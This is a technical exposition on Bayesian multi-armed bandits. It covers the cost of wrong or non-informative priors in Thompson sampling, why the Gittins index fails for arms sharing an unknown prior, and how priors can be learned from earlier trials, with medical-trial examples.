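When p is close to 1, the informative arm is the worse arm in the hard problem. Thompson sampling keeps pulling it with probability about 1−p, which loses roughly (1−p)HΔ in reward. Setting Δ near 1/√((1−p)H) gives the second rate.

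The proofs use a property of Bayes' rule. Let pₜ be the posterior probability of the true model before pull t. Whichever arm the policy pulls, the expected value of 1/pₜ₊₁, given everything seen so far, is 1/pₜ. This limits the chance that unlucky outcomes will make pₜ very small. If a doctor initially gives the true model a probability of one half, the chance that this probability ever falls to 5 per cent is at most one in ten.

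If the prior is correct, a truth with prior probability p comes up only a fraction p of the time, so regret of √(H/p) under that truth adds at most about √(pH) to the average. Average regret can be much larger when truths that the doctor considers rare are in fact common. Non-Bayesian methods can have the same problem. Liu and Li note that EXP4, a non-Bayesian algorithm that starts with weights on expert recommendations, has the same worst-case dependence on those weights up to logarithmic factors.

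### Priors meant to express ignorance

A doctor with no opinion might use a standard "non-informative" prior. For success-or-failure arms this is fairly harmless, since Thompson sampling with either the uniform prior or Jeffreys's Beta(½, ½) attains the lowest possible long-run regret rate, whatever the arms' fixed success probabilities are.

When rewards are normal with unknown mean and variance, the choice of prior can change how fast regret grows. Honda and Takemura (2013), in *Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits Depends on Priors*, compared priors that are flat in the mean and have a density proportional to (σ²)^(−1−α) in the variance. Setting α = −1 makes the prior uniform in σ², α = 0 gives the reference prior, and α = ½ gives the Jeffreys prior. For every α below 0, the regret of Thompson sampling matches the Lai–Robbins-type lower bound, including its constant. For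 α = 0 it misses the constant in some problems, and for α above 0 it can grow as a power of H instead of as log H.

The trouble starts when the better arm's first few rewards happen to be both low and close together. The posterior then concentrates on a low mean, and Thompson sampling may take a very long time to draw a value high enough to try the arm again. Suppose the arm has given n rewards, and let S be the sum of their squared deviations from their average. For small S, three quantities determine the damage:

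- the probability density of S is proportional to S^((n−3)/2);
- the chance per pull of returning to the arm is proportional to S^((n−1)/2 + α);
- the expected wait is the reciprocal of that chance.

Multiplying the density by the wait gives S^(−1−α), which does not depend on n. Its integral near S = 0, and so the average wait, is finite only if α is negative. A finite horizon caps the wait at H, so the average grows as the logarithm of H when α = 0 and as a power of H when α is positive. A negative α gives more weight to large variances, so the posterior has heavier tails and the arm is pulled again sooner.

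Honda and Takemura point out that the high average loss comes from enormous losses in a small fraction of runs. The Jeffreys and reference priors perform well in most runs, so someone who cares about the typical outcome might find them acceptable.

Deciding to use a uniform prior does not settle the choice either, because a prior that is uniform in one parameter is not uniform in another. A prior uniform in 1/σ has a density proportional to 1/σ² in σ, which is the Jeffreys prior again. *The Choice of Noninformative Priors for Thompson Sampling in Multiparameter Bandit Models* (Lee, Chiang and Sugiyama, 2023) shows that this prior fails for the same reason, and shows the same sensitivity for rewards uniformly distributed over an unknown interval. The paper's remedy is to keep the estimated spread from falling below a floor that shrinks as the arm accumulates data. Thompson sampling then attains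 the optimal long-run rate under the Jeffreys and reference priors too, although it no longer samples from a true posterior.

### A loss that does not fade

The doctor with the Beta(1, 3) prior never collected the data that would have corrected that prior. Cai and colleagues give an example in which a policy with a wrong prior keeps losing reward at the same rate, however long the horizon.

Each arm is either safe, with a success rate of ½, or risky, with a success rate of ¾ or ¼ with equal probability. The assumed prior is right about the safe arms but gives a risky arm only a 1/H² chance of having the ¾ rate. Thompson sampling pulls a risky arm only if it samples the ¾ rate for one, which with K arms has probability at most K/H² at each pull. Over all H pulls, the probability that it ever tries a risky arm is at most K/H.

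With one arm of each kind and H = 100, there is at most a 2 per cent chance that the policy ever pulls the risky arm. Half the time, that arm would have earned an extra ¼ per pull, so the average regret is about ⅛ per pull, or 12 successes in 100 pulls. At H = 10,000, the average regret is still about ⅛ per pull.

Computing the Bayes-optimal policy from the same prior does not help. Under the doctor's prior, one trial of the risky arm loses about ¼ of a success on average. Even if that trial revealed the arm's rate exactly, it could gain at most H × ¼ × 1/H² = 1/(4H), so she never tries it. A doctor with the correct prior would test the arm and need only a modest number of pulls to tell ¾ from ¼. As H grows, the reward lost to the wrong prior therefore approaches ⅛ per pull for the optimal policy as well. This is consistent with the 2H·TV bound, because the two priors are almost ½ apart in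 total variation.

Cai and colleagues offer the example as evidence that the penalty in their bound must persist. The example shows that the loss persists, but it doesn't test the size of their penalty. With two arms and H = 100, that penalty is about 1.4 per pull, which is more than any policy can lose.

The example also depends on a prior that becomes more pessimistic as the horizon grows. If the doctor gave the good case a fixed probability of 1 in 10,000, she would find a trial worthwhile with enough patients, though she would need at least about 10,000. Cai and colleagues use this distinction to reconcile two kinds of result about Thompson sampling. With a fixed problem and a prior that doesn't rule out the truth, regret per pull goes to zero. Worst-case results allow the problem to get harder as the horizon grows, with less and less prior probability on the truth.

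### When a wrong prior does little harm

Priors in practice are rarely that dogmatic, and the losses in a recent simulation were mostly small. *A Statistically Reliable Optimization Framework for Bandit Experiments in Scientific Discovery* (Li, Rafferty and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure for choosing how often to pick an arm at random instead of by Thompson sampling. The procedure tunes this share under an assumed prior for the success rates, and scores each design by its average reward minus 0.1 times the logarithm of the number of participants it needs for a reliable statistical test.

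The design was tuned for a beta prior with mean 0.35 and standard deviation 0.15, then tested on arms drawn from distributions with different means.

| True mean | Loss from tuning to the wrong prior | Loss from a random setting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.047 | 0.083 |
| 0.25 | 0.024 | 0.050 |
| 0.30 | 0.001 | 0.018 |
| 0.40 | 0.002 | 0.019 |
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.019 |

For true means from 0.30 to 0.50, the wrong prior caused almost no loss. At 0.20, the loss was equivalent to making the experiment 60 per cent longer. Errors in the standard deviation had a similar effect, with the largest loss when the true standard deviation was 0.09. But the assumed prior affected only the share of random choices, and Thompson sampling used a uniform prior throughout. A Bayes-optimal policy uses its prior in every decision, so the result is only indirect evidence about such policies.

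A doctor who is unsure of her prior might deliberately make it wide. Zhu, Duchi and Van Roy (2026), in *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit*, study what width costs when each arm's mean reward is a weighted sum of its known features, with d unknown weights. The weights have a normal prior centred on zero, the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, and rewards are unbounded. If s² is the sum of the weights' prior variances and r the largest size of any arm's feature vector, Thompson sampling's average regret is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

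σd√H + d·r·s.

In earlier bounds for such unbounded priors, the width s multiplied √H, so a wide prior appeared to increase the loss in every later period. In this bound, s adds a one-time loss from the initial exploration. The paper's lower bound shows that for many normal priors, no policy can avoid a loss of this size.

These averages are for weights that follow the wide prior. They measure the regret due to justified uncertainty, and do not directly cover a doctor whose prior is too wide. Regret is never negative, so if Q's density is at most c times P's everywhere, then any policy's average regret under Q is at most c times its average regret under P. This limits the regret in some cases where the prior is too wide. For example, the Beta(2, 2) density never exceeds 1.5, so a doctor who assumes a uniform prior when rates follow Beta(2, 2) has at most 1.5 times the average regret she expected.

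The reverse mistake has no such guarantee, because the Beta(2, 2) density vanishes at 0 and 1 and the ratio of the densities has no upper limit. The guarantee for wide priors also weakens quickly as the number of unknowns grows. If a doctor assumes twice the correct standard deviation for each normally distributed weight, c is 2 with one weight and 1,024 with ten independent weights.

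## Several arms drawn from one unknown prior: why the index theorem stops applying

A doctor who is unsure of her prior can put a hyperprior on its hyperparameters instead of widening the prior. Her results then update the hyperprior as well as her beliefs about each arm. This is the natural Bayesian response to an unknown prior. But if all the arms are drawn from the same unknown prior, a result on one arm is evidence about the others, so the index theorem doesn't apply, because it requires independent arms.

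Suppose a laboratory has developed several new treatments. Their success rates either all follow Beta(9, 1), with mean 0.9, or all follow Beta(1, 9), with mean 0.1, and a doctor thinks the two cases are equally likely. Every treatment starts with an expected success rate of 0.5. She gives treatment 1 to a patient and it succeeds. A success was nine times as likely under Beta(9, 1), so the probability of that prior rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The expected success rate of treatment 2, which nobody has tried, rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If treatment 1 had failed, it would have dropped to 0.18.

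Treatment 1's expected rate rises to 0.836, only slightly more than treatment 2's, because almost everything the doctor learned from the first patient was about the laboratory.

Treatment 2 has therefore changed without being pulled, which breaks a condition of the index theorem. Guha and Munagala (2013), in *Approximation Algorithms for Bayesian Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, point out that existing optimality proofs rely on being able to make a promising pull earlier without losing anything. In the laboratory example, treatment 2 looks much better after a success on treatment 1 than before, so the order of the pulls matters.

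### An example that defeats every separate score

A small example shows that the index rule can be suboptimal, which the failure of the proof does not establish by itself. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9. A safe arm always gives a reward of 0.6. Each of two unknown arms gives a constant reward, so one pull reveals its value. With probability 0.2 both unknown arms are live, meaning that each one's reward is drawn independently and is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1. Otherwise both rewards are 0.

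Considered alone, an unknown arm gives a reward of 0 with probability 0.8, 0.5 with probability 0.1 and 1 with probability 0.1. The best stopping rule is to pull it once and continue only if the reward is 1. The expected discounted reward is 0.15 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.05 and the expected discounted time is 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.9, so the index is 1.05/1.9, or about 0.553. This is below the safe arm's 0.6, so the index rule always pulls the safe arm and collects a total discounted reward of 6.

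Now suppose the decision-maker tries one unknown arm first.

- If it pays 1, she keeps it and collects 10 in total.
- If it pays 0, the other arm must also pay 0. She goes to the safe arm and collects 0.9 × 6 = 5.4.
- If it pays 0.5, the other arm pays 0.5 or 1 with equal chance, so she tries it. She keeps it if it pays 1 and otherwise goes to the safe arm. Her total is 0.5 + 0.9 × (½ × 10 + ½ × 5.9) = 7.655.

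The expected total is 0.1 × 10 + 0.8 × 5.4 + 0.1 × 7.655, or about 6.086, which beats staying safe.

If the two unknown arms were independent, with the same probabilities for each, the theorem would apply and staying safe would be optimal. Trying one arm would then earn only 5.91, because a payoff of 0.5 would reveal nothing about the second arm. The two problems differ only in how the arms are linked, so any calculation about a single arm gives the same result in both.

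No rule that scores each arm from its own history alone is optimal here, whether it uses the Gittins index or another score. The optimal policy ranks the second unknown arm above the safe arm if the first unknown arm yields a reward of 0.5, and below the safe arm if the first yields 0. Neither the second arm nor the safe arm has been pulled in either case, so such a rule would have to rank them the same way both times.

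The loss here is a modest 1.4 per cent of the attainable total. Staying safe is a mistake when the safe payoff is between 0.553 and about 0.636, and the largest loss in that range is about 3.5 per cent.

Following indices can lose far more reward under other kinds of dependence. Suppose exactly one of 90 arms yields 1, the other 89 yield 0, and an extra arm yields a tiny constant amount that encodes the good arm's number. Pulling the extra arm first earns about 9. But its index is close to zero, so a decision-maker who follows indices tries the 90 arms one by one and earns only about 1.1 after discounting. Arms drawn independently from one unknown prior cannot be linked in this way, because pulling one gives information about another only through what it reveals about the prior.

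### Hyperpriors that leave the theorem intact

The index policy is still optimal if each arm has its own independent hyperprior. Suppose the treatments come from different laboratories, and a separate coin toss for each one determines whether its prior is Beta(9, 1) or Beta(1, 9). Each arm then has a mixture prior, like the one in the earlier example of good and poor treatments. The arms remain independent, so a success on treatment 1 leaves treatment 2's expected rate at 0.5.

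The index theorem also allows every arm to have the same prior, provided the decision-maker treats that prior as known. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (2026) takes this approach when it applies the index to evaluating language models. One general prior for all arms remained broadly competitive across its benchmarks, and a common prior based on a benchmark's aggregate scores could improve performance further. The paper presents the common prior as a working model and does not argue that it is correct.

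The index theorem stops applying because the arms share uncertainty about their prior, but this uncertainty shrinks with experience. Once the doctor has tried enough of the laboratory's treatments to be nearly certain which prior they follow, the remaining uncertainty about each treatment is almost independent of the others, and the theorem's conditions nearly hold. Shared uncertainty matters most when the horizon is short or the discounting is steep.

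### Planning on the joint belief

In principle, dynamic programming still finds the Bayes-optimal policy when the arms are dependent. In the laboratory example, the doctor's beliefs depend only on the number of successes and failures on each treatment, so there are no more joint states than with independent arms. But because the index theorem no longer applies, the program can't work with one arm at a time and has to visit the joint states. With five treatments and 100 pulls, there are 47 trillion of them.

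Bubeck and Liu write in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2013) that looking for the optimal Bayesian strategy "seems hopeless" computationally unless the prior is a product of separate priors for the arms. *Value Directed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits with Structured Priors* (2017) adds that the Gittins index provably cannot be extended to most practical problems with correlated arms.

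Computer scientists have measured the difficulty more exactly in a simpler problem called Pandora's box, which the economist Martin Weitzman formulated in 1979. Each box contains an unknown amount and costs something to open, and the decision-maker may stop at any time and take the best amount she has found. The constant-payoff arms in the example above resemble these boxes because one pull reveals everything about an arm. For independent boxes, Weitzman found an optimal index rule, a special case of the Gittins index.

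*Approximating Pandora's Box with Correlations* (Chawla, Gergatsouli and colleagues, 2021) studies a version in which the amounts in the boxes are correlated and are prices to keep low. It proves that getting close to the best policy is essentially as hard as the Uniform Decision Tree problem, which is to identify which of m equally likely hypotheses is true using as few tests as possible on average. Known fast algorithms come within a factor of roughly log m of the optimum. *Optimal 4-Approximation for the Correlated Pandora's Problem* (Bansal, Huang and Zhu, 2025) reports that, as of October 2025, it was still unknown whether a fast algorithm can come within a fixed factor.

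Chawla and colleagues consider a model with the same structure as a shared hyperprior. The boxes follow one of m joint distributions, and the decision-maker does not know which. Under each distribution, the boxes are independent. The paper's algorithm comes within a constant factor of the optimum if, for every box, any two of the m distributions are either identical or at least ε apart in total variation. Its running time is the number of boxes raised to a power of about m²/ε², so it is practical only when there are very few candidate priors and they are easy to tell apart.

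The problem is much easier if the decision-maker must fix the order of the boxes in advance and can adapt only when she stops. Gergatsouli and Tzamos (2023), in *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations*, showed that the expected cost of Weitzman's rule is then at most 4.43 times that of the best fixed-order policy. Bansal and colleagues reduced the factor to 4 with a different algorithm, and no fast algorithm can do better unless P = NP. But with a fixed order, the decision-maker can't use one result to choose where to look next, which is part of what makes shared uncertainty valuable. These guarantees also concern minimising costs. No bounded factor is possible when the decision-maker maximises the amount found minus the opening costs, so the results do not carry over directly to bandit rewards.

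### Recomputed indices and the knowledge gradient

One practical response is to keep using the index but recompute it for every arm after every pull, from the updated joint belief. In the example with two unknown arms, a payoff of 0.5 from the first would raise the second's index from 0.553 to 0.955, and a payoff of 0 would lower it to 0. Scully and Terenin say such indices account for past correlations but disregard future ones. Recomputing would correctly adjust for the first unknown arm's payoff, but the rule never pulls that arm, because the arm's index leaves out what the payoff would reveal about the second.

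They recommend the method for Bayesian optimisation, the search for the best input to a function that is expensive to evaluate. Each input is then a box, and nearby inputs have correlated values. Because of these correlations, the optimality theorem no longer applies and the optimal policy is intractable to compute. In their benchmark tests, the recomputed index matched or outperformed most competing methods.

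The knowledge gradient is a rule that does take future correlations into account, though only one pull ahead. It assumes that the next pull is the last chance to learn anything, after which the decision-maker will always pull the arm with the highest posterior mean. With geometric discounting, each arm's score is

(its current mean) + γ/(1−γ) × (the expected rise in the highest mean after pulling it).

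In the worked example the multiplier is 9. Pulling an unknown arm raises the highest mean to 1 with probability 0.1, and to 0.75 with probability 0.1, since a payoff of 0.5 shows that the other arm is live too. Otherwise the highest mean stays at 0.6. The expected rise is 0.055 and the score is 0.15 + 9 × 0.055 = 0.645, above the safe arm's 0.6. The rule therefore starts with an unknown arm, and its later choices are optimal as well. A version that assumes independence when it looks ahead gives the unknown arm a score of 0.51, so it keeps pulling the safe arm.

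| Policy in the worked example | First pull | Expected discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | Unknown arm | 6.086 |
| Knowledge gradient using the correlation | Unknown arm | 6.086 |
| Thompson sampling from the joint posterior | Unknown arm with probability 0.15 | 6.044 |
| Gittins index, recomputed after each pull | Safe arm | 6.000 |
| Knowledge gradient assuming independence | Safe arm | 6.000 |

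Simulations with normal arms gave nearly the opposite ranking. *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy* (Edwards, Fearnhead and Glazebrook, 2016) compared these rules on ten arms whose true means came from a correlated normal prior. The correlation between neighbouring arms ranged from 0.37 to 0.95, and γ was 0.9 or 0.99. The recomputed Gittins index clearly earned the most. The knowledge gradient that used the correlation did clearly worse than the version that ignored it when choosing arms, and it took far longer to compute.

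All the rules in that comparison used beliefs updated with the correct joint prior. When Edwards and colleagues instead updated beliefs as if the arms were independent, every rule performed much worse. In these problems, most of the benefit of knowing about the dependence came from learning about several arms at once, and little or none came from taking it into account when choosing arms. They caution that ten arms is a small number, and that rules that ignore correlation when choosing might do worse with more arms.

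They could not explain why the correlated knowledge gradient did so badly. The rule has flaws unrelated to correlation. Take two independent success-or-failure arms, one at Beta(1, 2) and the other at Beta(1, 3). The first should be pulled because it has the higher mean and is more uncertain, and its Gittins index at γ = 0.9 is 0.500 against 0.380 for the second. But no single result on the first arm can put the second ahead, so the knowledge gradient adds nothing for learning to the first arm's score, which stays at 0.333. A success on the second arm would put that arm ahead, which raises its score to 0.25 + 9 × 0.0167 = 0.40, so the knowledge gradient pulls the worse arm.

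### Hierarchical Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling works unchanged for dependent arms, because it only requires a draw from the joint posterior. With a hyperprior, the easiest way to get one is to draw the prior first and then the success rates. After one success on treatment 1 in the laboratory example, the doctor draws the good prior with probability 0.9 and the bad one otherwise. If she draws the good prior, she then draws treatment 1's success rate from Beta(10, 1) and treatment 2's from Beta(9, 1). If she draws the bad prior, she uses Beta(2, 9) and Beta(1, 9) instead. She gives the treatment with the higher sampled success rate.

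*Deep Hierarchy in Bandits* (Hong, Kveton and colleagues, 2022) extends this to a general algorithm for arms arranged in a tree, such as products within categories within departments. When all the distributions are normal, the posterior has a closed form. For example, suppose several blood-pressure drugs belong to one class. Each drug's mean effect is normal around a class average μ with variance v, and μ itself has a normal hyperprior. If n patients have received a drug, their average response is a noisy reading of μ with variance v + σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single patient's response. The doctor combines these readings, weighted by their precisions, with the hyperprior. Given μ, she can update each drug separately.

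Let the hyperprior for μ have mean 10 mmHg and variance 10, with v = 10 and σ² = 100. Ten patients receive one drug and respond by 16 mmHg on average. Their average response is a noisy measurement of μ with variance 10 + 10 = 20, so the mean of μ rises to (10/10 + 16/20)/(1/10 + 1/20) = 12. The expected effect rises from 10 to 12 for every untried drug in the class and to 14 for the tried drug. The variance for an untried drug falls from 20 to 16.7. Even unlimited data on the first drug could not bring it below 15, because each drug gives only one measurement of μ and learning μ precisely requires trying many drugs.

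Drawing directly from a joint normal distribution over K arms takes time proportional to K³, whereas the top-down method takes time proportional to K. The hierarchy also reduces regret in experiments by Hong and colleagues, who prove a bound on average regret that improves on the one for Thompson sampling with independent arms by a factor that grows as a power of K.

The analysis assumes that the decision-maker knows the hyperprior's mean, the variances at every level and the noise. Hong and colleagues estimated these from data in their experiments. A hyperprior can make errors in the prior less serious, but somebody still has to choose the hyperprior.

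Thompson sampling also has a guarantee that does not depend on how the arms are linked. Bubeck and Liu proved that, with rewards between 0 and 1 and the correct prior, its average regret over H pulls of K arms is at most 14√(HK), which is the lowest possible order for a bound that covers every prior. Their result removes a logarithmic factor, but its constant is large. The earlier bound of √(½·HK·ln K), which also allows dependent arms, is smaller unless there are more than e³⁹² arms, far more than any real problem has.

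Dependence can also make learning much faster. Suppose the decision-maker knows the two mean rewards, μ* and μ* − Δ, but not which arm has which, as in Bradt, Johnson and Karlin's problem. For normal rewards with variance 1, Bubeck and Liu showed that Thompson sampling then has a regret of at most Δ + 578/Δ, however long the horizon. Regret doesn't show its usual logarithmic growth because every pull of the better arm also gives evidence that the other is worse, so the policy soon doesn't need to keep checking the worse arm. Srivastava, Reverdy and Leonard (2015), in *Correlated Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, found that a confidence-bound rule can also perform better by using the correlations in a normal prior.

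Despite its guarantee, Thompson sampling can be far from optimal. In the problem with 90 arms and an extra arm that identifies the good one, it never pulls the extra arm, because that arm is not the best under any draw. It earns about 1.1, the same as the index rule, when 9 is attainable.

### Exact regret when every pull informs about every arm

For one family of problems with dependent arms, researchers can now calculate the lowest possible average regret exactly, at least to first order. *Exact Bayes Regret and Asymptotic Optimality in High-Dimensional Gaussian Bandits* (Singhvi, Zou and Bhattacharjee, 2026) considers arms whose mean rewards are weighted sums of d known features. The d weights are unknown and the same for all arms, so each pull gives information about every arm. The weights have independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance τ², and the noise is normal with variance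 σ². Each period offers K new arms with random features, scaled so that an arm's mean reward also has variance τ². The number of pulls grows in proportion to d.

After s·d pulls, the average posterior variance of a weight approaches the positive solution v of

v² + (σ² + τ²(s−1))·v − σ²τ² = 0.

The policy does not appear in this equation, so to first order, learning proceeds at the same rate whichever arms the policy chooses. This is because, when d is large, choosing among a fixed number of random feature vectors barely changes what a typical chosen vector looks like. Singhvi and colleagues show that the chosen vectors can be matched with purely random ones at an expected squared distance of at most 2·ln(K)/d each, compared with a squared length of about 1.

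Exploration therefore gains nothing to first order, and the best policy is the greedy one, which always pulls the arm with the highest posterior mean. Write q for √(1 − v/τ²), which measures how closely the estimated weights line up with the true ones, and μ_K for the expected maximum of K standard normal variables. The regret per pull is then

μ_K·τ·(1 − q) for the greedy policy and μ_K·τ·(1 − q²) for Thompson sampling.

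The ratio is 1 + q, which starts at 1 and approaches 2 as q approaches 1. If σ = τ, then after d pulls, v is 0.618τ² and q is also 0.618. Thompson sampling then loses 62 per cent more per pull than the greedy policy, and its total regret so far is about 40 per cent higher. The extra regret comes from its random draws, which bring no useful extra information in this setting.

The result depends on the supply of new random arms. In the example with the safe arm, the set of arms never changes, and a greedy decision-maker would never pull an unknown one. Singhvi and colleagues note that correlated candidates, or a prior with different variances in different directions, could make some choices more informative than others. They also stress that the greedy policy is optimal only to first order and only on average over the prior.

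The weights really do follow that prior, and the decision-maker knows the correct τ and σ, so the theorem gives the regret from not knowing the weights but not the regret from not knowing their prior. If she were unsure of τ, she could give it a hyperprior, but the exact regret formulas do not cover that case.

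## Estimating the prior from earlier bandit problems

A hospital that runs hundreds of short trials can estimate its prior from earlier results instead of guessing it or choosing a hyperprior. A plug-in policy is one computed by treating this estimated prior as exact.

### What one pull cannot reveal

Suppose the hospital has tried each of many new treatments on exactly one patient. Under a Beta(α, β) prior, each trial succeeds with probability α/(α+β), so the hospital can estimate only this ratio from its records. It can't distinguish Beta(1, 1) from Beta(10, 10), however many treatments it tries this way, because both priors give a success probability of 1/2.

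A second pull of the same arm reveals how widely the success rates vary. The probability of two successes is the average of θ², which equals the squared mean plus the variance. For a beta prior it is

α(α+1) / ((α+β)(α+β+1)).

| Prior | Chance of success in one pull | Chance of two successes in two pulls | Gittins index, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.703 |
| Beta(2, 2) | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.635 |
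| Beta(10, 10) | 0.500 | 0.262 | below 0.545 |

If the hospital tries 100 treatments on two patients each, both patients should have the same result for about 67 treatments under a Beta(1, 1) prior and about 52 under a Beta(10, 10) prior. The standard deviation of this count is about 5 in either case, so 100 treatments are usually enough to tell these two priors apart.

Two pulls are sufficient only because the hospital assumes a beta distribution. If half of all treatments worked for 21 per cent of patients and the other half for 79 per cent, the mean and variance would be the same as for the uniform prior. The hospital could not distinguish the two cases with two pulls per treatment, or even with three, because both distributions are symmetric. Only the first n moments of an arm's prior can be learned from n pulls of that arm. With independent arms and a horizon of H, the expected reward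 of every policy depends only on the first H moments of each arm's prior. A hospital that sometimes gave one treatment to all H patients could therefore, in principle, learn everything about the prior that matters, but it would need many trials to estimate the higher moments accurately.

### From counts to hyperparameters

Simchowitz and colleagues estimate beta priors by the method of moments, which chooses α and β so that the model's first two moments match those in the data. Suppose an arm receives n pulls in each earlier problem, with n at least 2, and let X be its number of successes in one problem. Under a beta prior, X has a beta-binomial distribution. Write p for the average of X/n over the problems and q for the average of X(X−1)/(n(n−1)). These estimate the averages of θ and θ², so the estimated variance of the success rates is v = q − p², and

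α + β = p(1−p)/v − 1, with α = p(α+β).

For example, suppose the hospital tries 200 treatments on two patients each. Both patients recover with 60 of the treatments, exactly one recovers with 80, and neither recovers with the other 60. Then p = 0.5, q = 0.3 and v = 0.05, so α + β = 4 and the estimated prior is Beta(2, 2).

The estimate is unreliable when there are fewer records. With 50 treatments from Beta(2, 2) and two patients each, the estimated variance is zero or negative about one time in ten. Such an estimate is naturally read to mean that all new treatments have the same success rate, so there is nothing to learn about them. If that rate is 50 per cent and an established treatment works for 55 per cent of patients, the plug-in policy never tries a new one. At γ = 0.9 it collects 5.5 discounted successes. Under the true prior, trying the new treatment once and keeping it only after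 a success would collect 5.675. The hospital loses at least 0.175 discounted successes in every later problem of this kind, and it gathers no data on new treatments that could correct the estimate.

### How many earlier problems are enough

Simchowitz and colleagues proved how many exploratory problems are sufficient. For K arms with independent beta priors, their method pulls arm 1 at least twice at the start of each problem in a first batch, then does the same for arm 2 in a second batch, and so on. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated prior is within total variation distance ε of the true one if the number of problems is at least

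C·K²·ln(K/δ)/ε²,

where C depends on the true hyperparameters. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many problems. The number grows with K² because each problem tests only one arm and because the errors in the K separate priors accumulate.

Normal priors take more data if the arms may be correlated. Here the method pulls two arms at random in each problem and uses the product of the two rewards to estimate how their means vary together. The sufficient number of problems is now

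C·(K⁴ + K³·ln(1/δ))/ε².

Any given pair of arms appears in only about 2/K² of the problems, and there are about K²/2 pairs. If the covariances are already known, K² replaces K⁴. Going from 5 arms to 20 multiplies K² by 16 and K⁴ by 256.

The earlier sensitivity bounds limit how much reward these errors can lose. With ten patients, a Bayes-optimal plug-in policy loses at most 20ε successes, so ε = 0.05 limits the loss to one success. The general bound for Thompson sampling is 200ε, so guaranteeing the same limit requires ε = 0.005 and a hundred times as many exploratory problems. Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and actual losses can be much smaller.

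### Learned priors in simulations

The hospital can avoid estimating covariances by assuming they are zero, but this may lose much of the benefit. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated 10,000 problems with six arms and ten pulls each, and repeated the experiment 100 times. Rewards were normal with variance 1. Under their prior, each arm's mean had a variance of 1, and the arms were in two groups of three, with means that had a correlation of 0.9 within each group and none between groups. The prior mean was 0.5 for one arm, 0.1 for another and zero for the rest.

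One experiment compared Thompson sampling under the correct prior, a wrong prior with zero means and no correlations, and two learned priors. One learned prior estimated only the means and assumed independent arms, while the other also estimated the covariances. Both learned priors soon beat the wrong one. After 5,000 exploratory problems, the prior with learned covariances performed about as well as the correct prior, while the performance of the means-only prior levelled off much lower. With only ten pulls, it helps a great deal if one pull also gives information about two other arms.

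That comparison of final performance leaves out the reward lost during exploration, which took up half of the 10,000 problems. The published learning curves include this loss, but each point shows the result for whichever exploration length had worked best up to then. A real decision-maker would have to choose the length in advance.

In another experiment, the choice of policy mattered more than the accuracy of the prior. Each problem had 20 arms, ten pulls and one of 16 possible sets of fixed rewards, called tasks. Four tasks each had probability 0.225, and the other twelve shared the remaining 0.1. Each task had a different best arm. The other four arms never gave high rewards, but their rewards helped to identify the task, and a single pull of one of them almost always identified it.

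As in the earlier problem with 90 arms, Thompson sampling never pulled the arms that were useful only for information, even with the correct prior. It started with one of the best arms for the four common tasks when given the correct prior, and spread its first pulls over all 16 candidates when given a uniform prior. The knowledge gradient, which looks one pull ahead, started with an identifying arm under either prior. With the correct prior, it earned much more than every version of Thompson sampling. With a learned prior, it soon found the most useful identifying arm and earned nearly as much.

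### Learning the prior while collecting reward

Exploratory problems sacrifice reward to benefit only later problems, so in a hospital the early patients bear the loss. Suppose each exploratory problem loses a fixed amount of reward and there are N problems in all. After T exploratory problems, the error in the prior is of order 1/√T, so the bound on the loss in the remaining problems is of order N/√T. The T that minimizes the sum of this bound and the exploration loss grows like N^(2/3), and the bound on the average loss per problem then shrinks like N^(−1/3).

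*Meta-Thompson Sampling* (Kveton, Konobeev and colleagues, 2021) keeps a probability distribution over possible priors and has no separate exploration phase. At the start of each problem, the algorithm draws one prior from this distribution and runs ordinary Thompson sampling as if that prior were correct. At the end, it updates the distribution using the problem's results.

When the list of candidate priors is finite, their weights change the same way as those of the good and poor groups in the earlier mixture prior. In one of the paper's experiments, arm 1's success rate follows Beta(6, 2) and arm 2's follows Beta(2, 6), or the other way round, with equal probability. Two successes in two pulls of arm 1 have probability 0.583 in the first case and 0.083 in the second, so observing them raises the weight on the first case from 0.5 to 0.875.

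For normal arms whose prior variance is known, Kveton and colleagues proved that the extra regret from having to learn the prior means grows at most like K·H²·√N, apart from logarithmic factors, so the bound per problem falls like 1/√N. Because only the means are unknown, one pull of each arm per problem is enough to learn them. The version they analysed guarantees this by pulling every arm once at the end of each problem.

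The bound is far too pessimistic for the experiments that accompany it. In the experiment with two normal arms and 200 pulls per problem, the term for learning the prior exceeds the rest of the regret bound until about 90 million problems, even with all constants set to one. In the simulation, regret per problem approached that of Thompson sampling with the known prior after a few of the 20 problems.

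The experiment's settings also favoured learning the prior. The prior mean of each arm had a standard deviation of 0.5 across possible priors, whereas the arm's true mean varied by only 0.1 around it. When the two spreads were similar, learning the prior brought little benefit. A Bayes-optimal policy can do better than Thompson sampling with the known prior, which the paper calls optimal, so the results measure only how much worse Thompson sampling does when the prior is unknown. *No Regrets for Learning the Prior in Bandits* (2021) develops a related algorithm, AdaTS, which also keeps a distribution over the prior's parameters, and reports that it tolerates a misspecified hyperprior.

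### Records that depend on earlier results

Simple estimates of the prior can be wrong when the records come from a policy that reacts to results. Suppose success rates are uniformly distributed, and a doctor gives each new treatment to a second patient only if the first recovers. Half of the treatments then fail with the first patient, a third succeed with both, and a sixth succeed with the first but fail with the second.

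The true average success rate is 0.5. If the hospital pools all the patients, it gets 0.833/1.5 = 0.556, which is too high because it gives better treatments to more patients. If it calculates a rate for each treatment and averages those, it gets 0.417, which is too low because a treatment that fails on its first patient keeps a recorded rate of zero.

The same records give the right answer if the hospital uses the probability of each complete sequence. The first patient recovers half the time, so α/(α+β) = 1/2. After a first success, the second patient recovers two-thirds of the time, so (α+1)/(α+β+1) = 2/3. Solving the two equations gives α = β = 1, the correct prior.

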